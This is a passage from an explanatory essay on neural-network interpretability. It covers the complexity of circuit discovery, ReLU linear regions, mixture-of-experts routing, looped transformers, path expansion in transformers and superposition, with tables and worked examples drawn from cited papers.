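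One of their proofs starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a group of people includes *k* who all know one another. From any such group, they construct a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know one another, and two more. They choose the weights so that a sufficient circuit of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exists exactly when the group includes *k* mutual acquaintances. For *k* = 5, this is 17 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find the acquaintances quickly. The researchers conclude that full access to a network makes experiments possible but doesn't make the answers quick to find.

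Their follow-up, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), covers many more kinds of search:

| What the researcher looks for | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most *u* neurons that are sufficient for the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
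| At most *u* neurons that produce another input's output when given their values from that input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most *u* neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to every input on one list and to none on another | Fast | Unknown |

Assuming the standard conjectures, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit even close to the smallest in size. The problem remains hard when the network has only a few layers. The proofs concern plain ReLU networks, but a transformer's MLP layers are such networks, so Adolfi and colleagues expect the results to matter for neuron-level circuits in transformers too.

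A researcher can easily find a sufficient circuit with one indispensable neuron by repeated halving. The researcher puts the neurons in some order and deletes the first half. If the output stays the same, the researcher deletes more neurons in the next test, and if it changes, the researcher deletes fewer. The search ends when deleting one more neuron would change the output. 23 tests are enough for a model of GPT-3's size, which has roughly 4.7 million MLP neurons. But the circuit may still contain millions of superfluous neurons.

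Adolfi and colleagues think that existing automatic methods mostly find circuits of this weaker kind. A common method deletes one component at a time and keeps the deletion if the behavior barely changes. It runs fast, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in general. This would explain why circuits often contain unnecessary parts and why they fail on inputs outside the researcher's test set.

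### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues wanted circuits that provably work for a whole range of inputs. Their method also deletes one component at a time, but it keeps a deletion only if a verification program proves that the circuit's score for the correct answer stays within a set tolerance of the full network's score when both receive the same image. The proof must cover every image sufficiently close to one of three given images.

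They compared this with the usual procedure, which checks only the given images:

| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, usual method | Usual circuits that hold for all nearby images | Circuit size with proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
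| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

A filter is a group of neurons that detects the same small pattern everywhere in an image. The usual method took less than a second in each case, but most of its circuits failed on at least one image close to those used to find them. The circuits with proofs are only slightly larger and never fail within the chosen range.

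That range is small, since each pixel value in the digit network could change by at most 0.01. When the researchers raised this limit to 0.05, none of the usual circuits held across the wider range, and the circuits with proofs grew to nearly the whole network, an average of 28.8 of its 31 neurons. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

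Deleting components one at a time can also miss a simpler circuit. For example, one network in the paper computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x*, with a separate unit for each of the three terms. For positive *x*, removing any one unit changes the output, so the method keeps all three. Removing the first two together would leave the correct output, *x*. The researchers give conditions under which this can't happen, but even then the resulting circuit may not be the smallest possible.

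### The objection from trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Assuming the usual conjectures, they rule out a fast method that works for every network, but training may never produce the difficult networks. The proofs use networks designed to encode logical puzzles or groups of acquaintances. Training could hardly ever produce the SHA-256 transformer either, in its creator's view.

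Solvers also do well on many instances of NP-hard problems, as they did on the merged formula for counting Bs. Hadad and colleagues' verifier settled at least 95% of the checks on the usual circuits within its time limit, though the networks were very small.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. They argue that the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often produce circuits that are unfaithful to the network or inconsistent with one another. This evidence is weak, since poor search methods could cause the same failures in a network with simple circuits. They argue more convincingly that even if this structure exists, researchers have to identify it before they can design methods that reliably use it.

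Premise 2 therefore still fails despite the objection. The hard examples have no loops or branches either, so if trained transformers are easy to analyze, the reason must be something that training puts into their parameters. Only experiments on trained networks can settle how hard they are to analyze.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, shows how much a known structure can simplify analysis. Simas asks whether removing an input from a decision system would change any of its decisions. Checking this for even one input is coNP-complete if the system is a compact network of logic gates. Simas also examined a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion images. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every decision, but 15 were necessary for all possible images. The classifier is a decision tree,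 a series of branches in which each final node covers a simple set of images with the same answer, so Simas could establish the figure of 15 by comparing these sets in pairs instead of trying every image.

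## Whether the forward pass really has no branches or loops

Premise 1 says that a forward pass contains no loops or branches that depend on the data. Yet a programmer could write ReLU as a branch:

```
if z > 0: a = z
else: a = 0
```

In practice, the processor computes max(0, *z*) with the same instructions whether or not *z* is positive, just as if-conversion turns an `if` statement for ReLU into select(*z* > 0, *z*, 0). ReLU is not a branch in the strict sense, because it never changes which instructions run next. It still divides the inputs into two cases, which an analyst may want to study separately.

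### On/off patterns and linear pieces

A neuron is on if ReLU passes its input through and off if ReLU replaces it with 0. A network with *n* neurons has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns. For a given pattern, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the network computes a linear function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

The three-neuron network from the previous section, ReLU(*x* − 4) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 5) + ReLU(*x* − 6), has these pieces:

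| Input | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *x* ≤ 4 | None | 0 |
| 4 < *x* ≤ 5 | First | *x* − 4 |
| 5 < *x* ≤ 6 | First and second | (*x* − 4) − 2(*x* − 5) = 6 − *x* |
| *x* > 6 | All three | (*x* − 4) − 2(*x* − 5) + (*x* − 6) = 0 |

Only four of the eight patterns occur. For example, the second neuron can't be on while the first is off, because no number is above 5 but not above 4. In a single layer with one input, each neuron switches at no more than one point, so *n* neurons make at most *n* + 1 pieces. The patterns "none" and "all three" give the same function, so the total can depend on whether you count patterns or functions, and researchers do both. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) lists six definitions of a linear piece in use, which don't always agree.

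Stacking layers can multiply the pieces. The function *T*(*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy of *T* produces two such peaks, and each further copy doubles their number. Ten copies use 20 neurons and make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, whereas 20 neurons in one layer make at most 21.

### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

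*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that the cases can be arranged as a decision tree. The tree first tests whether neuron 1 is on, then neuron 2, and so on through the first layer. Given those results, the input to each neuron in the second layer is a weighted sum of the network's original inputs, so the tree can test it in the same way. Each final node holds the linear function for one pattern. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, where data passes through the layers once.

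Aytekin trained a small network to compute *x*² from examples between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four hidden neurons, which use a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.3 instead of replacing them with 0. The full tree has 16 final nodes, but after Aytekin removed impossible and redundant cases, five remained:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
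| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

This table is much easier to understand than the network's 13 parameters. The pieces are not symmetric around zero, so the network has not learned that *x* and −*x* have the same square. It also fails far outside the training range, giving about 32 instead of 100 for *x* = 10.

The method doesn't scale, however. Aytekin notes that 64 neurons in the first layer already give 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. If GPT-3's 4.7 million MLP neurons used ReLU, the number of conceivable patterns at a single token position would have 1.4 million digits.

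### How many pieces networks have in practice

Most conceivable activation patterns never occur. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) estimated in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that a typical network with *N* neurons and *d* inputs has about *N*ᵈ/*d*! patterns when *N* is much larger than *d*. A single layer of *N* neurons would have about as many, so depth adds few patterns.

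They tested the estimate on networks with three layers of 32 neurons. Along straight lines through the space of handwritten digit images, they found roughly 96 pieces, one per neuron. For networks with two inputs, the formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 pieces. They then trained the networks to memorize random labels, a task on which more pieces should help. The count rose, but never by more than a small constant factor.

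As the function *T* suggests, a neuron in a late layer can make many pieces only by switching on and off repeatedly as the network's input changes. The neuron's own input must then cross zero repeatedly, which requires very steep slopes or finely coordinated weights. Hanin and Rolnick argue that random starting weights rarely have these properties and that they are hard to produce by training.

*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports a similar gap between the estimated number of pieces and the theoretical upper bound. Going from two layers of 128 neurons to four raised the estimate from about 4,400 to 7,100, while the bound rose from 66 million to 4 × 10¹⁵. Training can also reduce the number of pieces near the training data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) replicated an earlier finding that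 this number drops late in training, as the network becomes less sensitive to small input changes designed to cause errors.

These low counts come from lines, planes and small networks, and even a count far below the maximum can be far too large to list. A digit image has 784 pixels, and when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound allows every pattern, or 2⁹⁶ patterns for their 96 neurons. The 49,152 neurons in one of GPT-3's MLP layers would make about 10¹²'⁰⁰⁰ pieces if they used ReLU and had random weights and offsets.

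Stargalla and colleagues proved that even counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer. For networks with two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one piece.

### Selection by degree

A common smoother relative of ReLU is Swish(*z*) = *z* · σ(*z*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

| *z* | σ(*z*) | Swish(*z*) | ReLU(*z*) |
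|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.03 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 4.97 | 5 |

A Swish neuron resembles a select instruction whose condition can be partly true. When its input is far from zero, it behaves almost like ReLU, but it has no switching point. Aytekin's construction formally covers such functions by treating them as infinitely many linear pieces, but a single neuron then gives the decision tree infinitely many branches, which he concedes may not be useful.

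Attention also selects by degree. If a head computes scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, the highest-scoring position gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the head almost copies that position's value, as if it had looked up one item in memory. The other weights are still positive, and the head performs the same arithmetic in both cases.

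If the input has only one token, attention computes only one score, so its weight is always 1. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use a fixed tree of linear pieces to describe how a token's vector changes from layer to layer when no other token affects it. In their account, attention to other tokens moves the vector from one tree to another. Since attention weights vary continuously, an analyst can't list every case the way they can for the *x*² network.

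### Branches or arithmetic

A ReLU network can be described exactly either as branches that select among linear pieces or as arithmetic, but the two descriptions suggest different ways to analyze it. If the branches matter most, an analyst should study one piece at a time, because an explanation that is correct in one piece may fail in the next. If the arithmetic matters most, a direction in the residual stream should keep its meaning across many pieces, so an analyst can explain the network without listing them.

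Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, tried the branch description as an interpretability method. A polytope is a flat-sided region of input space where all inputs produce the same on/off pattern. The researchers grouped words in context by the on/off patterns they caused in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth function, so "on" here only means above a threshold. They found groups with a consistent meaning, such as terms for patients in medical trials, even though the patterns leave out how strongly each neuron responds.

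In an image classifier, the boundaries between pieces were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. An untrained network didn't show this difference. The researchers also multiplied a layer's activations by larger and larger numbers, expecting the predicted class to change where the boundaries were dense. This held only partly, because the class often changed where there were few boundaries.

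Black and colleagues also extracted directions from GPT-2 with a standard statistical method, and most of these had one clear meaning across many pieces, as the arithmetic description predicts. They were unsure whether the branch description is worth adopting, since it replaces directions that are valid everywhere with ones that are valid only locally.

The arithmetic description seems more promising for large language models. Two different prompts are very unlikely to produce the same on/off pattern across millions of neurons, so a case defined by one exact pattern may cover little more than a single prompt. The branch description is still useful for small networks and for verification programs, which often split a problem according to whether a neuron is on or off. Premise 1 is true of an ordinary transformer's instructions, but it doesn't mean the network treats all inputs alike.

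### Routers that choose experts

Mixture-of-experts models do have branches. They replace the MLP in many or all layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores. Its output is

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*),

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ is its weight, which is 0 for every expert the router didn't choose. A computer could run all the experts and multiply most outputs by 0, but skipping them saves most of the work. A value computed at run time thus decides which instructions run.

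DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 58 such layers, each with 256 experts from which the router picks 8 for each token. There are about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 8 experts out of 256, which would give a token about (4.1 × 10¹⁴)⁵⁸, or roughly 10⁸⁴⁷, routes through the model. The actual number is lower because the model limits which groups of experts a token can combine.

An analyst could study the 14,848 routed experts in the 58 layers one at a time instead of examining every route, just as a tester can run every line of a program without trying every path. This would work well if each expert had a clear function that didn't depend much on which experts ran before it. The router's choice would then be evidence of what the model is computing, like the error code that helps a reverse engineer find the serial-number check in Photoshop.

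Experiments give this idea some support. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that neurons in small mixture-of-experts networks trained on artificial data were more likely to represent a single feature than neurons in ordinary (dense) networks. The paper leaves open whether this holds for large transformers.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often worked almost as well as many, whereas dense models usually needed several. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Individual neurons also matched concepts more clearly in models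 that run a smaller share of their experts. For example, Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

The comparison may favor mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. They also reported the best expert in the best layer, and a mixture-of-experts model has many more candidates than a dense one. They found that experts tend to do narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, rather than cover whole subjects such as biology.

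Experts are not cleanly separated by subject either, according to Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the output on different kinds of text, such as mathematics, medicine and code, in six models. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind:

| Comparison | Shared neurons |
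|---|---|
| Two samples of the same kind of text | 58–74% |
| Samples of different kinds | 15–24% |
| Two random selections | About 6% |

The neurons selected for only one kind of text were spread unevenly over experts that also processed other kinds. On average, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of these neurons. The router sent text of the matching kind to those experts more often than it sent other text there, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. The router's choice is therefore a useful clue to what the model is doing, but an analyst still has to look inside the experts.

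### Loops over layers

Some transformers, called looped transformers, also have loops in depth. They send the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. If the number of rounds is fixed, a compiler can unroll the loop, so premise 1 still holds. An analyst might hope that such a model is easier to understand because it has fewer distinct layers and each round might do the same thing.

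Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this on a simple task in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. The input lists an arrow from each node of a graph to another node, and the model must find where eight steps along the arrows lead from a given start. The researchers trained models that run a two-layer block six or eight times, checking only the final answer. When they decoded the state after each round, they found that the same model could advance mainly one node per round on one input and mainly two on another.

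They then froze a trained block and changed only the state that enters it. A small linear layer adjusted the vector at each token position separately, so it couldn't follow arrows itself. They trained one version of this layer to make the next round advance one step and another to make it advance two. On new graphs, the first version raised one-step accuracy from 48.2% to 99.6%, and the second reached two-step accuracy of 98.2%.

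Most of this control seems to work through attention. The researchers ran both versions on the same input and copied the attention weights of the block's second layer from the two-step run into the one-step run. The share of two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying the weights the other way raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. So the same instructions with the same parameters can do different things in different rounds, much as kh suggested for the unrolled Turing machine.

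The adjustments appear to select from operations that the block has already learned. When Wu and colleagues trained models to advance exactly one step per round, one-step control reached 100% but two-step control reached only 13.2%. In models trained on the final answer alone, one-step control reached 66.5% and two-step control 50.5%. Control also became less accurate with repetition. Applying the one-step version twice gave the right node in 93.6% of cases, but eight rounds that mixed the two versions did so in only 10.1%.

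In other looped models, the number of passes through the layers depends on the data. *Think-at-Hard* (Fu, You et al., 2026) adds a small network called a decider, which uses the state after each pass to determine whether the model outputs a token or runs the state through the layers again, up to a maximum number of passes.

Fu and colleagues built the decider after finding that extra passes can introduce errors. In Ouro, a looped language model, a second pass corrected 8.7% of next-token predictions but changed 2.1% from right to wrong. Their model skips the extra pass for 93% of tokens. Across nine tests of mathematics, question answering and programming, it scored on average 3.8 to 4.4 percentage points higher than models with the same number of parameters that always repeat. An analyst can also use the decider's choices to see which tokens it treated as difficult, which isn't possible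 with a fixed number of passes.

### Skipping and repeating layers in ordinary models

Models trained to run every layer once, in order, can often still produce the right answer when some layers are skipped or repeated. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, treated the layers of four pretrained language models as functions that a program can call, skip or repeat. Without changing any parameters, they searched for sequences of layers that gave correct answers to mathematics problems. For 71.9% of the problems that the models already solved, a sequence shorter than the normal forward pass also gave the right answer. A shorter sequence also corrected the answer for 34.0% of the problems that the models had got wrong.

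The search raised the share of the easiest problems that Llama-3.2-3B could solve from 37.7% to 85.0%, and the share of the hardest problems that Qwen3-8B could solve from 8.6% to 44.2%. These figures are an upper limit, because the search tried many sequences and counted a problem as solved if any gave the correct answer, so some of the successes may be lucky guesses.

Li and colleagues also trained a small network to choose a sequence of layers from the problem alone. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-3B, the network's first choice raised accuracy from 51.1% to 54.6% on the easiest problems and from 26.1% to 26.9% on the hardest. The small gains suggest that predicting a good sequence is much harder than finding one by checking answers. Still, the shorter sequences show that some answers don't need every layer, even though the normal forward pass always runs them all.

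## Width: how much happens at each step

Depth is the number of steps a calculation must take in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. Width is the number of operations that can happen at the same time within a step. One person adding eight numbers makes seven additions in a row. A team could add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, which is still seven additions but takes only three steps. A forward pass also works in parallel, with an enormous number of operations in each step.

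### The proportions of large transformers

GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an attention stage and an MLP stage, for a total of 192 successive stages. The dimensions in the table come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced a larger model, Gopher.

| | GPT-3 Small | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 125 million | 175 billion | 280 billion |
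| Successive stages | 24 | 192 | 160 |
| Entries in the residual stream | 768 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 9,216 | 10,240 |
| MLP neurons per token position | 36,864 | 4.7 million | 5.2 million |

GPT-3 has 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-3 Small but only eight times as many stages. Gopher is larger than GPT-3 but has fewer stages. A longer prompt also adds width but not depth. At GPT-3's maximum prompt length of 2,048 tokens, the forward pass computes 9.7 billion neuron outputs, still in 192 stages.

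These proportions are weak evidence of how many steps it takes to predict text. GPT-3's developers chose them to spread the work efficiently over their processors, and cited earlier research in which performance did not depend strongly on the exact proportions.

### Few places to stop and look

A reverse engineer can pause an ordinary program after any instruction and see what changed, which is often a single value. For example, with a starting debt of 1,100, the debt program from the first section produces 1,020, 940, 840 and so on, and an analyst can check a guess about the program against these values. In GPT-3, the residual stream at each token position has only 191 versions between the embedding and the final result, but each MLP stage adds 49,152 contributions to the stream at once.

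Adding eight numbers produces six intermediate results, whether one person adds them in sequence with a pencil or a team adds them in pairs. The person's results are a series of running totals, but the team's are four unrelated sums and then two, so the reader loses the single series to follow. More steps would not necessarily make a computation easier to follow, though, since SHA-256 has 64 rounds and is still hard to follow.

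Width makes a step hard to analyze mainly because the parts of the step can't be studied separately. A single neuron is simple, but all neurons write to the same stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 50-layer transformer. Halfway through, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its entries 100 to 1, and equally many will read from it later. The stream contains only the sum of what the neurons wrote, so the researchers looked for a way to separate the contributions.

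### Expanding the forward pass into routes

Their method, path expansion, works because layers only add to the stream. Suppose the stream is a single number *x*. The first layer multiplies the stream by *a* and adds the result, and the second does the same with *b*. The output is

(1 + *b*)(1 + *a*)*x* = *x* + *ax* + *bx* + *bax*.

Each term on the right corresponds to a route from input to output: past both layers, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. With *x* = 1, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the routes contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to the output of 12.

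In a transformer, matrices take the place of *a* and *b*, and a layer with 12 heads offers 13 options, one through each head and one past them all. The expansion also has to treat the attention weights as fixed. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record these weights, then running it again with the recorded values. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens if the model has no MLPs and we ignore layer normalization. The sum of routes therefore describes what information the heads move, but not how they determine which positions to move it from.

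GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons each. The number of routes depends on what counts as a stop:

| Possible stops | Options per layer | Routes through 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 13 | 13¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 13 × 2 = 26 | 26¹² ≈ 10¹⁷ |
| Attention heads and single neurons | 13 × 3,073 = 39,949 | 39,949¹² ≈ 10⁵⁵ |

For GPT-3, the number of routes through attention alone has 191 digits.

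GPT-2 Small has about as many routes through attention as a program with 44 independent branches has paths. Each run of the program follows only one path, but a forward pass adds up all the routes, although many may contribute almost nothing. The layers calculate this sum compactly, just as (1 + *b*)(1 + *a*) is shorter than 1 + *a* + *b* + *ba*. Expanding the layers into separate routes gives simpler terms, but a deep model has far too many to read one by one.

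### What the expansion explained in small models

In very shallow models, the terms are few enough to study. A transformer with no layers has only the direct route from embedding to output, so it can learn only which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

With one layer of attention and no MLP, each head adds one more term. Elhage and colleagues split this term into two tables. One shows how strongly each possible current token attends to each possible earlier token. The other shows how attending to an earlier token changes the score of each possible next token. Together they describe three-token patterns such as "keep … in mind", where "keep" occurs somewhere earlier in the text.

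The tables also explain why a head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise those of the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The first table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the second links it to "mind" and "bay", but neither records which preposition goes with which noun. The researchers often saw such errors in the weights.

With two layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and a second "D" has just appeared. A first-layer head has copied information about each token to the next position, so the stream at "urs" contains the information that the previous token was "D". A second-layer head at the new "D" uses this information to attend to "urs" and raise its score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the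 second head an induction head. It works even on repeated sequences of random tokens. The expansion of the output takes attention weights as given, so they also expanded the attention scores to explain how the head works.

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169 routes to the output: one direct, 24 through a single head, and 144 through two heads in turn. To measure how much the two-head routes matter, the researchers ran the model repeatedly with fixed attention weights and limited how many heads a route could pass through. Allowing two-head routes improved this model's predictions only slightly, but the researchers suspect that such routes matter more in larger models. They later corrected a published diagram because a software bug had hidden some of the interaction between heads.

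Even the one-layer model is hard to understand as a whole. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare knowing these entries to knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm is understood, and the remaining difficulty is mostly that nobody can keep so many entries in mind.

### Why MLPs stop the expansion

The expansion splits a sum into parts and follows each part separately. This doesn't work across a neuron, because the function *f* applies to the whole sum. If two routes contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU neuron's input, the output is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The effect of one route depends on what the others contribute, so no route has a fixed share of the output.

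MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them. An analyst can still expand the paths into the first layer's neurons and the paths from the last layer's neurons to the output, but analyzing what happens in between requires working out what the neurons represent. Olah compares attention-only transformers to functions that a programmer can describe entirely by their arguments and return values. Adding MLPs introduces unnamed intermediate variables that must also be understood.

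### Whether size is the whole explanation

People have eventually understood very large binaries, as Olah pointed out, so size alone doesn't make a program unreadable. But they do it one part at a time, which requires each part to make sense separately. Olah argues that understandable features would give a network an extreme form of this modularity, because each parameter could be read by itself as a connection between two features. A network twice as large would then take roughly twice as much work to understand. Without such features, an analyst can't divide the network into parts that can be studied separately.

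In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the LessWrong user 1a3orn calls matrix operations the easiest to understand and argues that the difficulty comes almost entirely from what the network learns rather than from its structure. Image classifiers combine detectors for lines and curves into detectors for eyes and faces, whereas a language model must represent anything that people can write about.

A theorem by Shane Legg gives this view some support. Legg proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) cites the theorem to argue that intelligent algorithms become complicated as they learn. The theorem implies that a very general predictor must be long, but a long program can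 still be well organized.

Other kinds of model may have the same problem. John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) discusses a diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the sidewalk wet. The diagram looks easy to read because a person chose and named its five variables. A system that learned millions of unnamed variables from data would lack this advantage, whatever mathematics it used.

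Several readers of 1a3orn's essay objected that structure adds difficulties. One mainly cited superposition, but also confused representations that can mislead researchers. 1a3orn conceded that the essay said too little about such concrete difficulties. Another reader noted that dense matrices connect everything to everything, which makes it hard to show that one activation does not affect another.

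A third paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that programmers write by hand, with a chess engine, an algebra package and a list of facts. If someone changed the entry for where penguins live, the chatbot's answers and poems about penguins would change to match. This program would cover the same domain as a language model but be much easier to read. Nobody has built one that performs as well, so the example shows only that the two sources of difficulty are distinct in principle.

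### A simple task that is still hard to explain

Researchers can test the two views by changing one factor and holding the other fixed. They can train networks with different structures on the same text and compare how hard it is to explain equally good predictions. If the domain causes nearly all the difficulty, structure should make little difference. They can also train an ordinary network on a task with almost no content. If the domain is the main cause, that network should be easy to understand.

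*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, provides evidence of the second kind. One group of networks reads a list of numbers and must give the position of the second-largest. ARC more or less fully understands a network in this group with 32 parameters. It has not fully explained the next largest one it studied closely, which has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and answers correctly 95.3% of the time.

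They did decode some of its 16 neurons. The network reads one number at a time and updates every neuron after each. Two of the neurons, A and B, approximately follow these rules, where *x* is the new number:

new A = ReLU(A + B),  new B = ReLU(*x* − A − B).

If both start at 0 and the numbers are 3, 7 and 5, they take these values:

| Number read | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
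| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Neuron A holds the largest number before the latest one. Neuron B holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't, so A and B add up to the largest number so far. Three more neurons compare the latest number with a maximum of earlier numbers, and two of them leave one earlier number out of that maximum. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum is the second-largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not explain them in the same way.

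Using the same idea, the researchers hand-built a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It has 22 neurons and reaches 99% accuracy. In the same architecture, 22 neurons require 726 parameters, many of which can be zero. This readable network does the same task as the trained one but is larger and more accurate. This is good evidence that structure matters, since neither size nor domain can explain why the trained network is harder to read.

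How far the result applies to language models is less clear, because the example is a recurrent network, not a transformer, and with only 16 neurons, training may have had to combine functions that a larger network could keep apart. ARC's standard for a full explanation is also stricter than most. The explanation must at least let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its parameters, without testing it on examples. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully. Hilton proposed the more modest goal of estimating a network's average error from its parameters at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

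## Superposition: more variables than storage places

ARC could explain neurons A and B because each held one quantity. A variable in a compiled program has lost its name but usually still has its own storage place, so a reverse engineer who identifies it once can recognize it in every instruction that uses it.

A program can store two variables, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, in a single memory cell by setting `cell = a - b`. Later instructions read max(0, cell) when they need *a* and max(0, −cell) when they need *b*. Both readings are correct unless *a* and *b* are both 1, when the cell holds 0 and both readings are wrong. This program has no jumps and every instruction is simple, but no memory cell holds *a* by itself. The example comes from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions.

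### Three features in two dimensions

With two numbers, a network can store three features. It gives them the directions

A = (1, 0),  B = (−0.5, 0.87),  C = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The network adds up the directions of the active features. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

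| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, ReLU removes the false readings of −½ for the other two, so the result is exact. When A and B are both active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to ½. When all three are active, their vectors sum to zero, so no method of reading could distinguish this case from one where none is active.

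ReLU is essential in the one-cell program because the best linear prediction of *a* from the cell leaves half of *a*'s variance unexplained, however rarely *a* and *b* are 1. Researchers often look for a feature by fitting a linear function to the activations, but a poor fit doesn't prove that the feature is absent, as Shi and colleagues point out.

### Why rare features can share space

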